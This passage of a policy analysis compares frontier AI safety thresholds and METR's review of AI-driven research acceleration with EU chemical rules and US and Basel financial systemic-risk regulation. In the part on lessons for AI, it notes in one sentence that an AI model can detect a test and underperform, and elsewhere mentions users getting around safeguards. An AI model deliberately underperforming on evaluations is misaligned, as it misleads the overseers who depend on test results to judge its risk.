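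METR also carried out a broader investigation, in which a small team spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures.

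| Estimate | Rate compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Estimate that includes models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier results may have understated its models' ability, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

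*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, progress without AI would have run at about 1.2 times the old rate, instead of 1.9 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the difference, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

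Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. An independent review makes the conclusion more credible than the company's word alone, but the public still has to trust the reviewer's judgement.

The day after METR's report, Cotra argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, the company declared that it had met the threshold, in a document for its planned share offering. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the explanation that Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, had said that Anthropic did not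 consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the report concerned a single model and the declaration concerned the direction of the company's research.

Anthropic could make this decision only because the wording is "observe or expect". Past scores could not settle the matter, since METR's main interval runs from well below two to well above it. A capability index also lags behind the research that raises it, so a company that waited for a clear doubling would act late. Anthropic is therefore sensible to rely on forecasts, particularly since the immediate consequences are modest. Forecasts would be a poor basis for a legal ban, because a developer could dispute them and a regulator would have little public evidence to defend them.

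The policy links the threshold to several plans, but crossing it does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop. The plans are to do ambitious security research, keep detailed logs of AI development and use AI to search them for problems, systematically check its models' behaviour, and improve its attempts to defeat its own safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that the company completed the last of these in October, ahead of its January 2027 target.

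Anthropic has promised to delay development in only two situations involving a model above the threshold. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model, and it must make a strong case that the risk is contained. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, and it must match their protections. If the evidence about competitors is unclear, neither promise applies, although Anthropic may still choose to pause.

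The policy also requires outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold. But Anthropic's declaration was about its expected progress and did not identify such a model. If Mythos 5.2 has not crossed the threshold, it is unclear whether the requirement applies yet, although METR has already reviewed one section voluntarily. Anthropic could remove the doubt by tying the requirement to its rate of progress as well as to individual models.

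### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The first versions of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also used effective compute to set when models should be tested. The interval was a twofold increase for OpenAI and a sixfold increase for Google DeepMind, which would take about four and ten months if effective compute grew ninefold a year. The two companies' 2025 revisions compare with Anthropic's July 2026 policy as follows.

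| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompts an assessment | The calendar, or a significantly more capable model | Release of a frontier model, or a large advance in capability | Early-warning tests with an alert level below the real threshold |
| Dangers with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons, misalignment, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, manipulation, automated research, misalignment |
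| How the company adds a danger | It revises the policy, with board approval | It applies five published criteria | It traces paths to severe harm and finds the minimum ability each requires |
| What follows | A published risk analysis and planned safeguards | Safeguards before release, and during development at the upper level | A review of the safety case before release, and stronger security |

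OpenAI's criteria are the most explicit. To get a threshold, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These requirements limit the "regulatory creep" that Anderljung and colleagues warned about, but they also exclude serious hazards that have no good test. OpenAI keeps a separate list of such subjects for research, including models that copy themselves without human help.

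All three companies define a threshold for automated research partly by general progress, but they set it at different levels. OpenAI's upper threshold includes a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind refers to progress substantially accelerated from historical rates, without giving a number. A company that tripled its rate of progress through AI could cross Anthropic's threshold and perhaps Google DeepMind's, but would not meet this part of OpenAI's.

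### One model as Fable and Mythos

Anthropic offers the same underlying model to two groups of customers under different safeguards, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

In October 2024, Anthropic described plans for tiered access, under which it would judge partners by their trustworthiness and the benefits of their work. Version 2.2 of its policy allowed reduced safeguards for trusted users if other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, gave equivalent protection. It also allowed the company to switch users to a weaker model in one dangerous field as an interim measure. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, similarly sent some requests to a weaker model.

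Neither a general trigger nor a test of the underlying model's hacking skill can distinguish Fable from Mythos, because both come from the same training run. The hacking test can show that the model needs protection, but Anthropic also has to consider who is asking and why. A hospital researcher may need detailed answers about viruses that would be risky to give to everyone, and both the researcher and the public can still use the model for ordinary programming.

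The arrangement depends on both the safeguards and the vetting working. A user who gets around Fable's restrictions gains the abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted organisations. Anyone who steals the model's parameters avoids both sets of restrictions, so security has to match the abilities of the underlying model, not the safer of the two products. The biological safeguards correspond to a threshold named in Anthropic's policy, but the policy has no such threshold for hacking, so Anthropic could relax the hacking safeguards without revising it.

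## Tonnage and hazard in chemical regulation

European chemicals law combines a general measure, tonnage, with evidence of specific dangers. Under the REACH regulation (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), adopted in December 2006, the safety data a company must supply depend mainly on how many tonnes of a substance it makes or imports each year. Other rules depend on the substance's hazards, such as whether it causes cancer, and most of them apply at any quantity.

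Chemical regulators distinguish hazard, a substance's capacity to do harm, from risk, which also depends on exposure, or how much of the substance reaches people or the environment. Cyanide is very hazardous, but it poses little risk while it stays in a sealed drum. Tonnage is a rough proxy for exposure but is almost useless for judging hazard.

### Data that grow with tonnage

A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Article 12 of *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), as REACH is formally called, sets four tonnage bands, each of which adds requirements to those of the band below.

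| Tonnes a year | Main additions |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Physical and chemical properties; short tests for irritation, skin allergy, acute poisoning and mutations in bacteria; effects on algae and water fleas |
| 10 to 100 | Mutation tests in mammalian cells; a 28-day toxicity study; a first screen for harm to reproduction; short-term effects on fish; a chemical safety report |
| 100 to 1,000 | A 90-day toxicity study; effects on unborn offspring; long-term effects on aquatic life; build-up in living things |
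| 1,000 or more | Fuller studies of fertility and development; sometimes a cancer study; long-term effects on life in soil and sediment |

Almost all the tests added as tonnage rises are for health and environmental effects. Chemexcil's *Guide on the application of REACH Regulation*, written for Indian exporters, lists extra physical and chemical tests only at 100 tonnes. EcoMundo's *Understanding the REACH regulation n°1907/2006 on chemical substances* lists a safety report from 10 tonnes upwards. This report assesses the substance's hazards. If the substance proves hazardous, the report must also estimate exposure and describe safe use.

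In the two highest tonnage bands, a company can register before finishing the additional studies. It proposes the tests, and ECHA decides which should go ahead. This avoids some needless animal testing. In the top band, the proposal includes a timetable, according to reachonline.eu's *ANNEX X*. A company whose production grows into a higher band must tell ECHA immediately what further information it needs.

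For a substance in the lowest band that was already on the market when REACH began, reachonline.eu's *ANNEX VII* requires only physical and chemical data unless the substance meets certain screening criteria. The criteria cover substances that computer predictions or other evidence suggest may cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, or may persist and accumulate in the environment. They also cover some other suspected hazards if the substance is widely used. Whether a company must run more expensive tests can thus depend on a cheap prediction of a specific danger. Companies must also hand over any relevant information they already have, even if their band doesn't require it, as ECHA's *Steps to gather information for low tonnage substances* (2017) points out.

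The bands apply to each company separately. A company that imports nine tonnes of a substance into Europe has to register it, but ten companies that import 0.9 tonnes each do not.

### Controls that depend on hazard

The regulation on classification, labelling and packaging (CLP) has no minimum tonnage. Before a company sells a substance, it must compare the available evidence with the criteria for each hazard class. For poisoning by mouth, the criterion is the estimated dose that kills half of the test animals.

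| Category | Dose, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 5 |
| 2 | Above 5, up to 50 |
| 3 | Above 50, up to 300 |
| 4 | Above 300, up to 2,000 |

A substance in the first three categories carries a skull and crossbones on its label, while one in the fourth carries an exclamation mark. Other laws rely on the same classification system. The EU's cosmetics rules, for example, use it to ban most carcinogens. The list of classes can also grow. *CLP* (Stapelfeld, 2026) describes four recent additions, which cover substances that disrupt hormones and persistent substances that either accumulate in living things or move easily through water.

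REACH imposes further controls on "substances of very high concern". These include known or presumed carcinogens, mutagens and reproductive toxicants, and substances that are persistent, toxic and accumulate in living things. Authorities can add others of equivalent concern case by case. Once a substance is on the Candidate List, anyone who supplies a product containing more than 0.1% of it by weight must disclose this to business customers and to any consumer who asks.

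The European Commission can then move the substance to Annex XIV, the authorisation list in *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2006). After a set date, companies need permission to use any amount of it. The Commission can also restrict or ban particular uses of a dangerous substance under Annex XVII.

Tonnage still plays a small part in these controls. A company must notify ECHA of a Candidate List substance in its products only if the total exceeds one tonne a year. ECHA also considers volume when it recommends which substances to put on the authorisation list first. This is a sensible use of a general measure because it ranks substances that authorities already know to be dangerous.

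The hazard rules also depend on tonnage indirectly. CLP requires companies to use existing evidence about health hazards but doesn't generally require new studies, and much of the evidence comes from registration files. If a company makes five tonnes a year of an older substance that the screening criteria don't flag, there may be no study of its effects on reproduction. The classification rule still covers the substance, but without a study nobody will classify it as toxic to reproduction, even if it is.

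### Registration deadlines that combined both

Tens of thousands of substances were already on the European market when REACH took effect in 2007. Article 23 of the regulation gave companies up to 11 years to register them, in three stages.

| Deadline | Substances due |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2010 | Classified carcinogens, mutagens and reproductive toxicants from 1 tonne a year; substances classified as very toxic to aquatic life, with possible long-term effects, from 100 tonnes; all others from 1,000 tonnes |
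| 1 June 2013 | All others from 100 tonnes |
| 1 June 2018 | All others from 1 tonne |

A company that made two tonnes a year of a classified carcinogen had to register it by 2010, while one that made the same amount of an unclassified dye had until 2018, seven and a half years longer. The hazard condition set earlier deadlines for substances that a tonnage rule alone would have left until last, and the tonnage condition covered substances about which little was known.

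The early deadline helped only with hazards that were already known. If the dye also caused cancer but nobody had tested it, it would have followed the ordinary schedule. Registering the highest-volume substances first was still a reasonable way to look for unknown hazards, since they probably reached the most people.

Since Brexit, Britain has set its own registration deadlines, using a mix of tonnage and hazard similar to the EU's. Ranger (2026), in *EU REACH regulation*, reports that in December 2025 the government confirmed plans to move the deadlines from October 2026, 2028 and 2030 to October 2029, 2030 and 2031. The first group, which includes the most urgent substances, would get the longest extension.

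### A separate quantity limit for each hazard

REACH sets the same tonnage bands for every substance and then adds hazard rules. The EU's law on major industrial accidents, *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), usually called Seveso III, sets quantity limits that depend on the hazard.

The directive applies to sites and sets two tonnage limits for each hazard class. A site that reaches the lower limit must notify the authorities and have a policy for preventing major accidents. At the upper limit, it also needs a detailed safety report and emergency plans. The lower limit is five tonnes for the most acutely poisonous substances but 5,000 tonnes for many ordinary flammable liquids.

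Some substances have limits of their own. Ammonium nitrate, which farmers use as fertiliser and miners use in explosives, has four pairs.

| Form of ammonium nitrate | Lower limit (tonnes) | Upper limit (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Fertiliser that can keep decomposing once it starts | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Fertiliser grade | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| Technical grade | 350 | 2,500 |
| Rejected ("off-specs") material | 10 | 50 |

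The main ingredient is the same in all four rows, but the lower limit varies by a factor of 500. A rule based on weight alone would either exempt dangerous stores of rejected material or burden every large fertiliser depot.

A site may also hold several dangerous substances, each below its own limit. The directive therefore has a summation rule:

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1

Here q is the quantity of each substance on the site and Q is the limit for that substance. The site is covered if the total is 1 or more.

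Suppose a warehouse holds 200 tonnes of technical-grade ammonium nitrate and 750 tonnes of a potassium nitrate fertiliser with limits of 1,250 and 5,000 tonnes. For the lower tier, the sum is

200/350 + 750/1,250 = 0.57 + 0.60 = 1.17

The warehouse is covered, although neither substance reaches its own limit. For the upper tier, the sum is

200/2,500 + 750/5,000 = 0.08 + 0.15 = 0.23

The site therefore has the lower-tier duties but doesn't need the full safety report.

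Dividing each quantity by its limit puts very different substances on a common scale. The limit for arsenic trioxide is 0.1 tonnes, so 50 kilograms is half the limit. For technical-grade ammonium nitrate, half the lower-tier limit is 175 tonnes. The directive would not add those two shares together, however, because it calculates separate totals for health hazards, physical hazards such as fire and explosion, and hazards to the aquatic environment. Arsenic trioxide is a poison, while ammonium nitrate makes fires and explosions worse. The two nitrates belong in one sum because both feed fires.

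### What REACH missed

REACH's largest gap is at low tonnage. In 2020 the European Commission's Chemicals Strategy for Sustainability set a goal of identifying every carcinogen made in or imported into the EU, whatever the volume. REACH can't meet this goal with its existing tonnage bands, because it requires a cancer study only in the highest band, and only under certain conditions.

REACH also exempts polymers (the long-chain molecules that make up plastics) from registration, no matter how many tonnes a company produces. Companies must still register many of the smaller molecules they use to make polymers, but a polymer can behave differently from its ingredients.

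Registration files have also been less complete than the law requires. ECHA checks that each new file contains the required parts, but this check doesn't cover the quality of the data. The law originally required ECHA to examine at least 5% of the files in each band more thoroughly. The Commission's 2018 review of REACH identified inadequate files as a serious problem, and in 2020 the EU raised the minimum to 20%. A tonnage threshold could thus bring the right substances into the system and still leave regulators without usable evidence.

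REACH also mostly assesses one substance at a time. In the European Commission's *Researchers call for greater consideration of chemical mixtures* (2026), scientists criticise EU rules for ignoring "coincidental" mixtures, which form when people or wildlife encounter chemicals from unrelated sources. Suppose a river contains one chemical at 60% of its safe level and another at 50%. If their effects add up, the total is 110%, but separate assessments would find both acceptable. Seveso III adds up quantities on a single site, but REACH has no general rule for adding up exposures.

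One remedy is a mixture assessment factor, which would make the limit for each substance stricter to account for exposure to the others. With a factor of five, exposure to any one substance would have to stay below a fifth of its safe level. *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (Lorusso, 2026) describes a newer version that divides an acceptable total risk among substances according to how much each contributes. This would place most of the burden on the largest contributors, but regulators would need to know far more about actual exposure.

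Hazard-based rules avoid the low-tonnage gap, but they have been slow. The Commission announced new hazard classes in its October 2020 strategy, but according to Stapelfeld, companies did not have to apply them to new substances until May 2025 or to new mixtures until May 2026. Restrictions can also take years. In January 2023, five countries proposed restricting PFAS, a group of thousands of very persistent compounds used in products such as non-stick pans and firefighting foam. More than three years later, the EU's environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, said the restriction could still come by the end of 2026, according to Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026).

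The PFAS proposal is unusually broad, so it is a poor guide to how long a typical restriction takes. But it does show that regulators can agree a hazard is serious and still spend years deciding which uses to ban.

### The revision that the Commission dropped

The 2020 strategy also promised a revision of REACH. According to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), the Commission postponed the revision several times, and the board that reviews its proposals rejected a first version in September 2025. On 27 April 2026 Roswall told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not reopen the law, because industry needed certainty.

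The decision leaves the main structure of REACH as it was. A registration requirement for polymers now appears to be ruled out. The Commission can still amend the annexes through comitology, a procedure that relies on committees of national representatives instead of a new law. It could use this procedure to demand more data in the low tonnage bands or to introduce a mixture assessment factor. When Lorusso wrote in September 2026, the Commission had not made clear which changes it would pursue.

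Industry groups welcomed the decision, while civil society groups opposed it. They disagreed partly over whether hazard alone should trigger controls. The European chemical industry's association, Cefic, wants regulators to base decisions on analysed risk as well as hazard, according to pinfa, a group of flame-retardant producers. A substance that never leaves a sealed factory process may be hazardous without posing much risk, so banning it for its hazard alone would be unnecessary. But estimating exposure takes time and depends on information that companies control. Automatic hazard-based rules make most sense for severe, irreversible harms and for products whose use regulators can't easily track.

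The EU has meanwhile relaxed some hazard rules through a separate package. Dobler (2026), in *Chemikalien-Omnibus*, reports that the Council adopted it in November 2026 and that the whole package should save at least €363 million. Companies will have 15 months instead of six to introduce new labels, so in some cases buyers will wait nine months longer for a new warning.

### What carries over to AI

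Tonnage and training compute are both simple quantities that companies can estimate, but tonnage is a proxy for exposure and compute is a proxy for potential hazard. Making twice as much of a solvent may double people's exposure to it without making it more poisonous, whereas training a model with twice as much compute changes the model and may give it a new ability. The closest equivalent of tonnage for AI models is therefore the number of users, which Röttger and colleagues considered as a criterion.

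Heim and Koessler compared compute thresholds to an American ecological screening that measures the concentration of a contaminant, which is also closer to exposure than to hazard. Experience with chemicals therefore supports the idea of a first filter that is easy to apply, but it does not show that compute is a good one.

Chemical hazards are also easier to test than AI capabilities. Laboratories in many countries follow the same OECD test methods, and regulators accept one another's results. Unlike a solvent, an AI model can detect a test and underperform, and its measured abilities can change when somebody finds a better prompt. A fixed table of categories like the one for poisons would be much less reliable for hacking ability, and nobody yet has the evidence to write one for help with biological weapons.

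Exposure can also grow faster for an AI model than for a chemical. A chemical company usually needs new equipment or suppliers to move from 10 tonnes to 1,000, so regulators have time to demand more tests. A downloadable model can go from no users to millions within days. If AI regulators copied the REACH bands by adding tests as user numbers grew, many results would arrive too late. They could instead base testing requirements on planned access, with more demanding tests for a public release than for a trial with vetted customers.

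Despite these differences, Article 23 is a useful model for entry triggers. It let evidence of a serious hazard override a low tonnage, and used tonnage to rank everything else. The revoked American executive order similarly set a lower compute threshold for AI models trained mainly on biological sequences. AI regulators could apply the same principle to any small model that has already shown a dangerous ability.

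They would also need a way to find such models. CLP's hazard rules cover every company, but only some companies have to produce evidence for registration, so hazards can be missed. REACH's screening criteria partly address this because companies can apply them without running a full set of tests. AI regulators might similarly ask developers of small models what data they used and require a quick test if the answer raised concern. This would still miss hazards that the screening questions didn't cover.

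The lesson from incomplete files applies almost unchanged to AI. A rule that requires developers to submit safety reports achieves little if nobody reads them critically. ECHA has tens of thousands of files, so it has to check a sample. The EU's AI Office is responsible for far fewer models and could examine every report if it has enough specialists.

Seveso III's summation rule is harder to transfer to AI because it relies on substances in the same group being able to contribute to the same accident. A model with half the skill needed for a dangerous cyberattack and half the skill needed to make a pathogen can't necessarily do either, so adding its scores would mean little. The rule makes more sense for user numbers. If the threshold were ten million users and a developer divided 12 million equally between two similar versions of a model, each version would be at 0.6 of the threshold, but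 the sum would be 1.2, so the developer couldn't avoid the threshold by splitting its users. A regulator could also set a lower user threshold for a more dangerous model, as Seveso III does for rejected ammonium nitrate.

Despite the failed revision, the Commission can still change the data requirements for low tonnages because they are in annexes, but the exemption of polymers from registration is in the main text and will probably remain. The EU AI Act has a similar division. The Commission can amend the 10^25 compute threshold by delegated act, but it can designate only general-purpose models, and removing that limit would take a new law. A specialised protein model could therefore remain outside the systemic-risk rules even if the Commission lowered the threshold.

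## Size and activity in financial regulation

The failure of one bank can cause others to fail, whereas a chemical accident at one factory rarely causes accidents at others. Suppose bank A owes bank B $10 billion, and B has $8 billion of capital to absorb losses. If A fails and repays nothing, B fails too. Banks can also harm each other without any loan between them. A bank in trouble may sell its bonds quickly, which lowers their price and reduces the wealth of every other holder. Depositors who see one bank fail may withdraw their money from similar banks.

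In finance, systemic risk is the risk that a whole system breaks down, not just one of its parts. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* traces this definition to Kaufman and Scott. The 2008 crisis showed that the risk extends beyond ordinary banks. Lehman Brothers was an investment bank, and AIG, whose rescue involved up to $182 billion in government commitments, was an insurer. Regulators then had to decide which firms needed stricter rules.

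### A size threshold and Silicon Valley Bank

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 used size to decide which American banks faced stricter safety rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation*, the rules applied to every bank with more than $50 billion in assets and covered capital, ready cash, stress tests and plans for an orderly failure.

In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in assets but let the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, apply the rules to banks with at least $100 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks* counted five domestic banks between $50 billion and $100 billion, which the change exempted, and 11 between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve sorted the remaining banks into four categories, using size and indicators such as foreign business and reliance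 on short-term funding. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) later entered the category with the lightest requirements.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had about $212 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review. It had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as technology companies deposited their money. Most of these deposits exceeded the deposit insurance limit, and the bank had invested them mainly in long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March. Two days later the government guaranteed all its deposits to stop the panic from spreading.

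The government thus treated a bank below the $250 billion threshold as a danger to the financial system. Before Congress raised that threshold from $50 billion, the rules also contained a trigger based on foreign exposure. The strictest liquidity rules applied to a bank with either $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. SVB never reached $250 billion in assets, but its foreign exposure passed $10 billion in 2020.

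One of those rules required a minimum liquidity coverage ratio:

ratio = liquid assets ÷ expected net outflows over 30 days of stress

The ratio had to be at least 100%. The Federal Reserve calculates that SVB's ratio in February 2023 was 82.6%, a shortfall of about $14 billion. A looser version of the rule would have applied to SVB from October 2023, and the bank would have passed it with 102.5%.

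The shortfall implies expected outflows of about $80 billion (14 ÷ 0.174). Even if SVB had met the full requirement, it would have had about $80 billion in liquid assets to cover more than $140 billion of actual and expected withdrawals in two days. Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the Federal Reserve's conclusion that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure, though they would probably have made the bank more resilient. SVB might also have kept its foreign exposure below $10 billion to avoid the stricter requirements.

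Supervision failed too. SVB entered the group of banks with more than $100 billion in 2021, and its supervisory team grew from about eight people to 20. But many requirements had long transition periods, so the stricter standards began to apply only in July 2022, and the Federal Reserve's first stress test of the bank was due in 2024. SVB repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests from July 2022, and its managers responded partly by adopting less conservative assumptions. Supervisors still rated its liquidity as satisfactory.

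Davis Polk, a law firm, points out that the Federal Reserve's inspector general blamed the looser rules for weaker supervision only for the period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. On that account, a lower threshold would have helped mainly by bringing closer supervision earlier in the bank's growth.

A more specific measure would not necessarily have worked better. Supervisors commonly compared a bank's "core" deposits with its total assets, and SVB's funding looked stable by this measure. But the measure didn't show that the deposits were mostly large, uninsured and from one industry. A quiz about viruses has a similar flaw, because it tests something related to the danger but not the most important part of it.

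### Designating companies one at a time

The Dodd-Frank Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, which can designate a non-bank company for supervision by the Federal Reserve. Two thirds of the voting members, including the chair, must agree that the company's financial distress, or the nature of its activities, could threaten the country's financial stability.

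In 2012 the Oversight Council adopted a numerical screen as the first of three stages. A company passed to the next stage if it had at least $50 billion in assets and met at least one of these conditions:

- $30 billion of credit default swaps (contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults) written on the company's own debt
- $3.5 billion of liabilities from derivatives
- $20 billion of debt
- assets at least 15 times its equity
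- short-term debt equal to at least 10% of its assets

The screen therefore combined a general measure with signs of particular weaknesses. It only selected companies for study. The Oversight Council then examined each company before voting, and it designated four.

| Company | Designated | Designation ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | Oversight Council withdrew it |
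| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | Oversight Council withdrew it after the company shrank |
| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | October 2018 | Oversight Council withdrew it |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | A federal court struck it down |

MetLife, an insurer, sued. The court found that the Oversight Council had departed from its own guidance, in which it had said it would consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. The Council had instead assumed that MetLife was in distress and asked what would follow. The court also found that the Council had not properly estimated the losses other firms would suffer and had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The government appealed but dropped the appeal in 2018.

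MetLife defeated its designation by attacking the regulator's reasoning, and the judgment did not establish that the company was safe. Such a challenge is harder when a statute applies to every bank above a certain size.

In December 2019 the Oversight Council dropped the numerical screen and adopted an activities-first approach. It would look for risky products and practices across the financial system, ask existing regulators to deal with them, and consider designating a company only if that failed. It also committed to weighing costs and benefits and to assessing the likelihood of distress. In November 2023 it abandoned the activities-first approach and both commitments.

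It proposed restoring them in March 2026. The proposal would also raise the standard for designation (Federal Register, 2026). The 2023 framework referred to events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support the economy, whereas the proposal would require a threat of severe damage to the economy. Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) says the changes would lengthen and narrow the path to designation.

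The U.S. Treasury (2026) reported in July that the Oversight Council was still working towards final guidance. Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) lists no vote on the guidance at the September meeting. As of early December, the proposal does not appear to be final, so the 2023 guidance still applies.

### Should regulators start with firms or activities?

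The Oversight Council's proposal argues for starting with activities, partly because existing regulators usually know more about the products and designating a single company can distort competition. If 50 companies engage in the same risky practice, a rule about the practice covers all of them, while designating the largest leaves out 49. In American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*, Jonathan Gould, who heads the agency that supervises national banks, argues for addressing risks "at their source." He previously worked on MetLife's challenge as a private lawyer.

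*Over the Line* (Labonte and Perkins, 2021) describes the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s and early 1990s, in which more than 1,000 mostly small institutions failed. By one estimate, the crisis cost taxpayers about $124 billion. A rule that covered only the largest institutions would have missed most of the institutions that failed.

Supporters of designation reply that a company can be dangerous because of the way its activities combine. In 2008 AIG needed cash at the same time for its business selling protection against defaults and its business lending out securities. Regulators applying separate rules to each might not have seen that both could drain the company's cash in the same week. The Oversight Council also cannot force other regulators to act, because its formal recommendations to them are not binding. If it has to try an activities-based approach first, it may lose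 time in a crisis. The Council gave a similar reason for the 2023 reversal, saying the change would help it respond to threats whatever their source.

The dispute over costs and benefits depends on how likely a company is to fail, which is hard to estimate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's failure would cost the economy $1 trillion and that designation would reduce the chance of failure by a fifth. If the company had a 0.5% chance of failing each year, designation would prevent $1 billion of expected harm a year. If the chance were 0.1%, it would prevent only $200 million. A designation that cost $500 million a year would be worthwhile in the first case but not in the second, and very large companies fail too rarely for anyone to tell reliably which case applies. The 2026 proposal partly reflects this difficulty: because failures are unpredictable, it would not require the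 Oversight Council to find that distress was reasonably likely.

Neither approach has produced any recent designations. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by a group of federal inspectors general, found that the Oversight Council did not identify or select any company for designation between December 2019 and July 2024. The council's committee on designations never met in that time, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The 2023 reversal had made designation easier for the last eight months of that period. The auditors drew no conclusion about whether the process was adequate, and perhaps no company needed designation, but a power that regulators do not use gives little protection against risks from companies that a size threshold misses.

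### A score with five parts

Bank supervisors from around the world took a third approach through the Basel Committee. The committee identifies global systemically important banks, the ones whose failure would do the most damage internationally, by giving each large bank a score. The BIS, the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee, lists five categories, each worth 20%:

- **Size:** the bank's total exposures.
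- **Cross-border activity:** its business outside its home country.
- **Interconnectedness:** its lending to and borrowing from other financial firms.
- **Substitutability:** how hard it would be to replace services such as payments and the safekeeping of securities.
- **Complexity:** for example, its holdings of derivatives and of assets that are hard to value.

Most categories combine several indicators. PocketLaw reproduces the American version of the calculation:

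indicator score = (bank's amount ÷ world total) × 10,000 × weight

Multiplying by 10,000 turns a market share into basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. A bank with 1% of the world total on every indicator would score 100. The BIS sets the cutoff at 130, so a bank needs an average share of about 1.3% to reach it.

In an invented example, Harbour Bank is mid-sized and holds securities for investment funds in many countries. Prairie Bank is three times as large but lends mostly in its home country.

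| Category | Harbour Bank | Prairie Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 60 | 180 |
| Cross-border activity | 120 | 30 |
| Interconnectedness | 130 | 140 |
| Substitutability | 400 | 80 |
| Complexity | 90 | 50 |
| Average | 160 | 96 |

Harbour Bank is on the list and Prairie Bank is not. Harbour's average score is (60 + 120 + 130 + 400 + 90)/5 = 160, which is high enough to qualify. A threshold based on size alone, set between 60 and 180, would have put Prairie on the list and kept Harbour off. State Street, an American bank that specialises in safekeeping, is a real example of a bank like Harbour. It is on the list even though some much larger American lenders aren't.

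The score also determines how much extra capital a bank must hold as a safeguard. The requirement is 1% of risk-weighted assets for scores from 130 to 229, and it rises in steps to 3.5% for scores from 530 to 629. Finadium's *Basel Committee details additional indicators in G-SIB assessment* reports that the 2025 list had 29 banks, the same number as in 2024.

According to the BIS, the committee found in 2013 that the substitutability category was affecting the results more than it had intended, so it capped that category at 500. Without the cap, a bank with 9% of the world's payments and safekeeping would get 900/5 = 180 points from this category alone and automatically be on the list. With the cap, it gets 100 points and needs at least 30 more from the other four categories.

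The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. The Basel Committee chose this deliberately, whereas the Oversight Council lost in court partly because it had promised in its own guidance to consider vulnerability. The score is also relative, so if every bank doubled its cross-border lending, no score would change, even though each failure could do more harm. Because the score is an average, two banks that both score 160 need the same extra capital, even if one is dangerous because it is hard to replace and the other because it is complex.

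International insurance supervisors began with a similar list. In 2013 they helped identify nine insurers as globally important, including AIG, MetLife and Prudential Financial. In 2019 they adopted the Holistic Framework, under which they monitor risks across the whole sector as well as at individual insurers. They can require extra measures from any insurer with a worrying exposure, such as cash needs it might not be able to meet. The Financial Stability Board, which had published the list, formally discontinued it in December 2022.

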